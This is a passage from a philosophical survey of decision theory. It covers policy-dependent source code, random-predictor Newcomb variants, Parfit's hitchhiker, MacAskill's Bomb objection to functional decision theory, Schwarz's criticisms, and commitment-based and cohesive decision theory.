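Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) tries to avoid impossible suppositions altogether. A robot might learn that its source code is a program called A and then take action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. The robot still feels that it could have taken action Y, but if it supposes that A returns Y, it supposes something false about a fixed calculation.

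One of Taylor's alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows if it takes X and if it takes Y. Once it knows that it took X, the question about Y no longer has a useful answer. This avoids strange possible worlds, but two observers who know different things may judge the same decision differently. An observer who has already worked out the robot's action can't use these "if" sentences to judge whether that action was good. An agent that becomes certain of its action too early can also fall into the five-and-ten trap.

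Taylor came to prefer the other alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had taken Y after seeing code A, its strategy would have been different, which requires different code. The robot would therefore have had some other program, B, and would have seen B when it looked. Both A and B are ordinary programs, and each returns only what it really returns. This also blocks the spurious proof, because an agent that takes the $10 doesn't run A, so "Program A takes $5" implies nothing about that agent.

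What the robot sees when it inspects its code now depends on its whole strategy, including how it would act later. Whether the hitchhiker sees the town depends on the hitchhiker's strategy in the same way, but the robot's case needs no predictor.

In the discussion, a reader asked what a world containing program B would be like. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between turning left, which has always yielded 10, and turning right, which yields 5. To evaluate turning right, it has to imagine having been built to turn right despite everything it has learned. The most probable world containing such a robot might be very different from the real one, and turning right might yield 100 there. The robot could then sometimes turn right because of a reward that exists only in an imaginary world.

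Taylor conceded that this might be a problem, but thought the usual approach stranger, because it requires us to imagine that a program which maximises the reward from turning left nevertheless turns right. It is easier to believe that a robot that turns right isn't such a maximiser. This is a good reason to imagine different code, but it doesn't tell us which world to put the code in.

Another reader suggested making B the same as A except for the one response being considered, which keeps the rest of the world nearly unchanged. Taylor regarded this as one version of policy-dependent source code, and warned that some environments could penalize programs with clumsy special cases. That can't happen in a fair problem, so we can represent a strategy by any program that implements it, provided that we don't also change the digit of pi, the weather or the rewards.

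### A predictor that is right by luck

All the methods above require specifying what should change with the strategy. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* tests this with a predictor who doesn't examine the agent. Omega has a numbered list of all programs up to some enormous limit on running time. It draws one at random and runs it with that program's own number as both inputs. If the program returns "one box", Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box. The player is also a program from the list. It receives its own number and the number of the program Omega drew, and takes one box or both. What should the player do if the two numbers are equal?

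A programmer choosing which program to enter should pick one that always takes both boxes. This holds even though, when the numbers match, the player's own code has determined what is in the box, which seems to make this an ordinary Newcomb problem and favour taking one box. If Omega draws a program that takes one box when the numbers match and both otherwise, that program earns $1,000 less than one that always takes both. Otherwise the two do equally well.

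One reader shrank the list to two programs that differ only in their response to equal numbers. When the numbers are different, both programs take both boxes. There are two ways to imagine the player changing its response:

| What we change | One box if equal | Both if equal |
|---|---|---|
| which program the programmer enters | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| the player's program everywhere, while the other takes one box if equal | $1,000,500 | $501,000 |

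In the top row, the list still contains one program of each kind whatever the programmer does. In the bottom row, the player replaces itself in the world with a new response, including in Omega's list. The list then contains two programs that take one box on equal numbers and none that takes both. But the list was supposed to contain every program, so changing the player's response can't increase the number of one-boxers on it. The top row is therefore the right comparison for the programmer.

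*Lucky Omega Problem*, a later version, replaces the boxes with a prisoner's dilemma. A programmer enters an agent that tries to maximise the programmer's utility. Omega draws an opponent at random, favouring simple programs, and truthfully tells the agent whether the opponent has the same source code. Omega always tells the opponent "yes", and in this problem it also tells the agent "yes".

With the payoffs given earlier, entering a program that always defects earns 1 more than entering one that cooperates only on "yes" if Omega draws the latter, and the same otherwise. UDT therefore recommends defecting. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because the same function controls the opponent. Causal decision theory also recommends cooperating if the agent thinks it may be the opponent, which hears "yes" far more often than the player does.

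A commenter on both posts attributed the disagreement to conditioning. Cooperating is best if we consider only cases where the two programs match, since Omega is then a perfect predictor, but defecting is best if we consider every possible draw, since the opponent is then unrelated to the agent. This explains much of the disagreement, but *Lucky Omega Problem* also describes an argument for cooperating that considers every draw. Many programs on the list may use the agent's decision procedure with slightly different code. If the procedure returned "cooperate" on hearing "yes", all of them would cooperate, and the player, having heard "no", could defect and get 3 instead of 1. Like the bottom row of the table, this argument depends on changing programs on Omega's list that the programmer can't change.

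The post tentatively suggests that a prediction matters to an agent only if the prediction and the agent's behaviour have a common cause. If so, to evaluate another strategy, we should change the things that would have been different if someone had given the agent that strategy. The driver's forecast would have been different, because she studies the passenger in front of her. The stranger would still have accepted the coffee, and the digit of pi and Omega's list would have been the same.

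This rule treats identical robots differently depending on where their code came from. If an engineer copied one robot's code into the other, giving the first a different strategy would have changed both, so they should cooperate. If two engineers happened to write the same code independently, changing one robot would not have changed the other, so each should defect. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating in both cases. The rule also assumes that the agent could have been given another strategy at some point. That point is easy to identify for a program entered in a contest, but much harder to identify for a person dying in the desert.

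## Should the agent keep to the strategy once it has seen the observation?

Comparing strategies tells the hitchhiker which one it would be best to have. But suppose the driver has already brought the agent to town. We then have to keep two claims apart:

- Judged before any observation, "pay in town" is the best strategy.
- Now that the agent is in town, paying is the rational thing to do.

Updateless decision theory holds both that paying is the best strategy to adopt in advance and that the agent should still pay after seeing the observation. A causal decision theorist can accept the first claim, and even wish she were the sort of person who pays, but still think it irrational to hand over $50 for nothing. The expected utilities of strategies directly support only the first claim.

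### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

The philosopher David Gauthier defended the second claim for promises. According to *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (Parfit, 2001), he argued that people who negotiate agreements can't always conceal their intentions, so they do better if they really are trustworthy. He concluded that it is rational for them to act on this disposition, and so to keep a promise even when they know that keeping it will be worse for them.

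Parfit thought that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to make oneself disposed to do it. In his view, if the man in the desert could take a pill that made him keep his promises, he should take it, but he would be acting irrationally when he later handed over the reward.

One of Parfit's objections is that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. The hitchhiker benefits from being disposed to pay until the driver has acted on her prediction. After that, the hitchhiker would be $50 better off without the disposition. So if it is rational to act on the disposition that is best to have, we need to know when it has to be best. Gauthier's conclusion follows only if that time is before the prediction, and a defender of the standard theories will ask why that time should still matter once the hitchhiker is in town.

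### Agents that can't bind themselves

If the hitchhiker could sign an enforceable contract before the driver made her prediction, causal and evidential decision theory would both recommend signing. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the standard theories with this kind of argument. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses one of their examples, which has no predictor. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his co-authors attribute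 her loss to her inability to bind herself, not to the theory she follows.

Meacham replies that an agent with extra options faces a different problem, and a theory's success there doesn't excuse its failure in the original one. The failure would be excusable if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding, but Meacham constructs one that can. This theory, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. Like UDT, it recommends following the strategy that scores best in advance, in this case by the agent's initial beliefs and utilities.

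Cohesive decision theory also has odd results. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under the theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and strategies are scored on the assumption that the agent will carry them out.

### The Bomb case

The best-known objection to acting on the best strategy is a case called Bomb, which MacAskill presented in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019. An agent must take one of two open boxes. It sees a bomb in Left and will burn slowly to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, and her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last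 person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later prediction.

Assume that she predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note. An agent that finds Left empty should obviously take it for free, so only the response to the bomb is in question. If D is the loss from burning to death, measured in dollars, the two strategies are worth

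$$EU(\text{Left})=-10^{-24}D,\qquad EU(\text{Right})=-100\,(1-10^{-24})$$

An agent that would take Left almost always finds it empty and pays nothing, while one that would take Right almost always finds the bomb in Left and pays $100. Taking Left is therefore the better strategy unless death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the risk of dying from taking Left is an average loss of $10⁻¹⁷. An agent that valued its life at $10²⁶ would have to be willing to pay $10¹⁷ to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

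The result depends on the predictor being extremely accurate. If its error rate is ε, taking Left is better only if D is below 100(1 − ε)/ε. If D is $10 million, the predictor must make fewer than about one mistake in 100,000. If it were wrong 1% of the time, an updateless agent would pay the $100.

MacAskill objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which requires an agent that is certain what each action will lead to to choose the one with the highest utility. Averaging over possible cases makes sense for an agent that doesn't know which case it is in, but this agent does know. It must either lose $100 or burn to death, and the nearly 10²⁴ cases in which Left is empty don't change that. Bermúdez (2010) raises a similar problem for *resolute choice*, the view that an agent should carry out a plan even after the plan has become locally worse. The agent has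 to act from a different perspective than the one from which the plan looks compelling.

Like Parfit, MacAskill would assess the person and the act separately. It can be right to be a certain sort of person, because of how others respond to them, even if that person does the wrong thing when it is time to act.

### Replies to Bomb

In the discussion below MacAskill's post, Abram Demski compares the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. The bet was good, and the gambler was unlucky. But unlike the gambler, who has already lost, the agent can still take Right.

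A user named Vaniver gives an example without this weakness. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent can win $2 or lose $1. She pays a winner only if she predicts that the winner would have paid after losing. The agent loses and could walk away with no further consequences. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the agent should walk away, but agents that would do so never win anything, while agents that would pay gain 50 cents on average. The example is a small-scale counterfactual mugging, so someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging will probably refuse in this case too.

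Other readers pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in town. This is more awkward for critics, because many people who would take Right also want to pay the driver. Critics could say that the cases differ because the hitchhiker was rescued for being the kind of agent that pays, while the agent looking at the bomb has gained nothing from being disposed to take Left. But Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't allow for that difference, so critics would need another principle.

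Demski also argues that a decision problem should come with a procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge strategies by how well they do under that procedure. In Bomb, the procedure nearly always gives an empty box to agents that would take Left. If the problem were only a choice between certain death and losing $100, with no predictor, an updateless agent would pay the $100. So the two sides disagree partly about what the problem is, since MacAskill starts it when the agent sees the bomb and Demski starts it before the prediction.

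MacAskill says that the predictor ran a simulation but doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, and one commenter argues that this matters. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the real agent's response to a bomb didn't affect the prediction, and UDT recommends taking Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A purely selfish agent might then take Right, reasoning that a simulation ends once the choice is made, so the choice matters only if the agent is real. UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories and not to being a particular individual within one.

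Another reader objected that even a selfish agent would want to commit to Left before opening its eyes. The reply was that the agent had made no such commitment, and the participants agreed that Right would then be rational for it.

### Schwarz's criticisms

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection with much lower stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer threatens to ruin the agent unless it pays $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but fallible predictor, and the agent knows that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, because the agent can no longer avoid the blackmail. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, refusing is the better strategy to choose in advance only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

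The LessWrong user dxu replied that the "you" in the story may not be real. It may be a hypothetical agent whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, and if it refuses, it is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He understood dxu's point but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

Schwarz accepts that selfish agents that refuse blackmail often do better on average, because they face fewer threats. But he prefers to compare how theories perform in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. Once the threat has arrived, paying costs the agent $1, while refusing ruins it. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one. Neither test can settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to score whole strategies or acts after the observation.

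Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should consider how the agent's dispositions affect the problems it will face. But the engineer could change what the agent values instead of how it decides. An agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying would refuse blackmail even if it followed causal decision theory. In our notation, this changes U(h) but not the decision rule. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

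His strangest example is about a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A causal decision theorist in his position has no children and a better life. This objection depends on counting the father's decision as an output of the same function as the son's. If we suppose only that the son had been given another strategy, the father's decision stays the same.

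### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* (Schwarz, 2021) examines when an agent should carry out a plan that it would have been rational to choose. A plan is *rationally choosable* if it would be rational to pick it when the options are whole plans. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each step, it is rational to do what the plan prescribes. We might expect every choosable plan to be implementable, at least if the agent's values stay the same and it learns nothing relevant while carrying out the plan.

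Schwarz tests this on an example by Arif Ahmed. An agent first plays a small Newcomb game, in which the opaque box contains $100 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The other box is empty. Before learning what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

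| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal decision theorist treats the prediction as fixed, so for each plan that bets "right", some plan that bets "wrong" does better whichever prediction was made. But once she has chosen her boxes, she is confident that the prediction was right and bets accordingly. Schwarz thinks she should take one box and bet "right", even though she knows that taking both and betting "wrong" would pay $50 more. He doesn't see this as a flaw, because she controls only her present choice and should treat her later choices like those of another person.

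Scoring whole strategies gives the same recommendation without the conflict. If the predictor is never wrong, the four strategies are worth $125, $75, $25 and −$25, so the best strategy is also the one Schwarz would carry out.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of choosing the boxes by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. The only choosable plan is then to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which yields $75 on average. An agent that chooses one step at a time can still get $125, so being able to choose a whole plan leaves the agent worse off. Schwarz shows that, on his preferred version of causal decision theory and leaving aside some unusual cases, a choosable plan is implementable unless having control over the whole plan indicates that the options are worse.

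A commenter offered a harder case, which Schwarz called worrying. An agent picks box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. The predictor leaves empty the box she expects the agent to end up with, puts $100 in the next box, and puts a bill for $100 in the one after that. With a perfect predictor, keeping the first box yields nothing and swapping always loses $60. Suppose the agent is holding A. If the predictor expected it to keep A, B contains $100, so swapping yields $40 instead of nothing. If she expected it to swap, A contains the bill, so swapping loses $60 instead of $100. Swapping is $40 better either way, so a causal decision theorist swaps, which the predictor foresaw, and pays $60 for an empty box.

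These results don't directly cover Bomb, because they assume the agent learns nothing relevant between its choices. But Schwarz's point about control does apply, since the agent can't now remove the bomb.

### Keeping a commitment to one's past self

A proposal from July 2026 keeps the updateless recommendations but treats them as commitments rather than claims about which act is rational. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should commit to refusing blackmail if it can do so before the blackmailer makes her prediction. So the agent could commit in general to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It then pays the driver in town out of loyalty to its past self. It takes Left in front of the bomb for the same reason, though it wishes it could take Right.

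This makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people sometimes keep promises they regret. It also fits Ferrero's account of ordinary decisions in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010). Deciding to do something later doesn't set off a mechanism that forces the agent to do it. The agent is still in rational control when the time comes, and the earlier decision seems to have authority over the agent.

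But someone who agrees with Parfit can accept all of this and still call the final act irrational. Like the promise made by Parfit's stranded traveller, the commitment helps only if the agent would keep it.

The timing of the commitment also matters. Meacham imagines a Newcomb predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes, because no commitment she makes can influence the prediction. To get the updateless answer, she would have to ask what it would have been good to commit to before she existed.

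### Which earlier standpoint?

EU(π) uses probabilities from before the observation, but its definition leaves open how far back to go. Meacham considers three options: the first beliefs the agent ever had, the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence at all (its *ur-priors*), and the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in its situation. He finds the first option arbitrary and the second more attractive. But philosophers disagree about whether only one set of ur-priors is reasonable. If several are, two agents with the same evidence and values could get different recommendations.

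What an agent should do can depend on which beliefs it uses to evaluate strategies. Suppose an agent comes into existence already certain of what the two transparent boxes contain. If it uses these first beliefs, it should take both boxes, because no strategy affects the contents, but if it uses ur-priors that leave the contents open, it should take only the large one. Similarly, an agent facing counterfactual mugging should refuse to pay if the probability of tails was below about 1% from the earlier standpoint.

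In Bomb, an agent choosing its strategy before it sees the note might also allow for a prankster who puts a bomb in Left and forges the note whatever the agent would do. If there is a prankster, an agent that takes Left dies. If the agent values its life at $10 million, taking Left is the better strategy only if a prankster is less than about 1/100,000 as likely as the genuine predictor. MacAskill's description rules pranksters out, but nobody could be that confident in real life.

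MacAskill has a more basic objection to relying on earlier beliefs. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. If he judges by his earlier beliefs, it seems he should choose avocado. Demski answers that a strategy can respond to what the agent has learned, and that "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" has a higher expected utility in advance than "always choose avocado".

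Meacham's first formula works if the agent has learned something about its tastes, but not if its basic values have changed. An agent that once cared only about the happiness of others and now cares only about money would still have to serve its old values. His second formula combines the agent's present utilities with its estimate of its initial beliefs.

An agent may also face a problem that it never considered beforehand. Meacham notes that cohesive decision theory, unlike the theories of Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman, doesn't require the agent to have made any plan or commitment, only that one strategy would have scored best. This holds even if the problem seemed extremely unlikely, because multiplying the probability of all its histories by the same small number doesn't change how the strategies rank, as long as the response has no effects elsewhere.

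If the problem has a probability of exactly zero, however, the agent's response to it doesn't affect any strategy's score, so all responses tie. An agent's first beliefs may well give no probability to a problem that it didn't yet have the concepts to describe. Ur-priors avoid this if they give every possible problem some probability, but the agent may never have held those beliefs, in which case it is harder to describe taking Left as loyalty to a past self.
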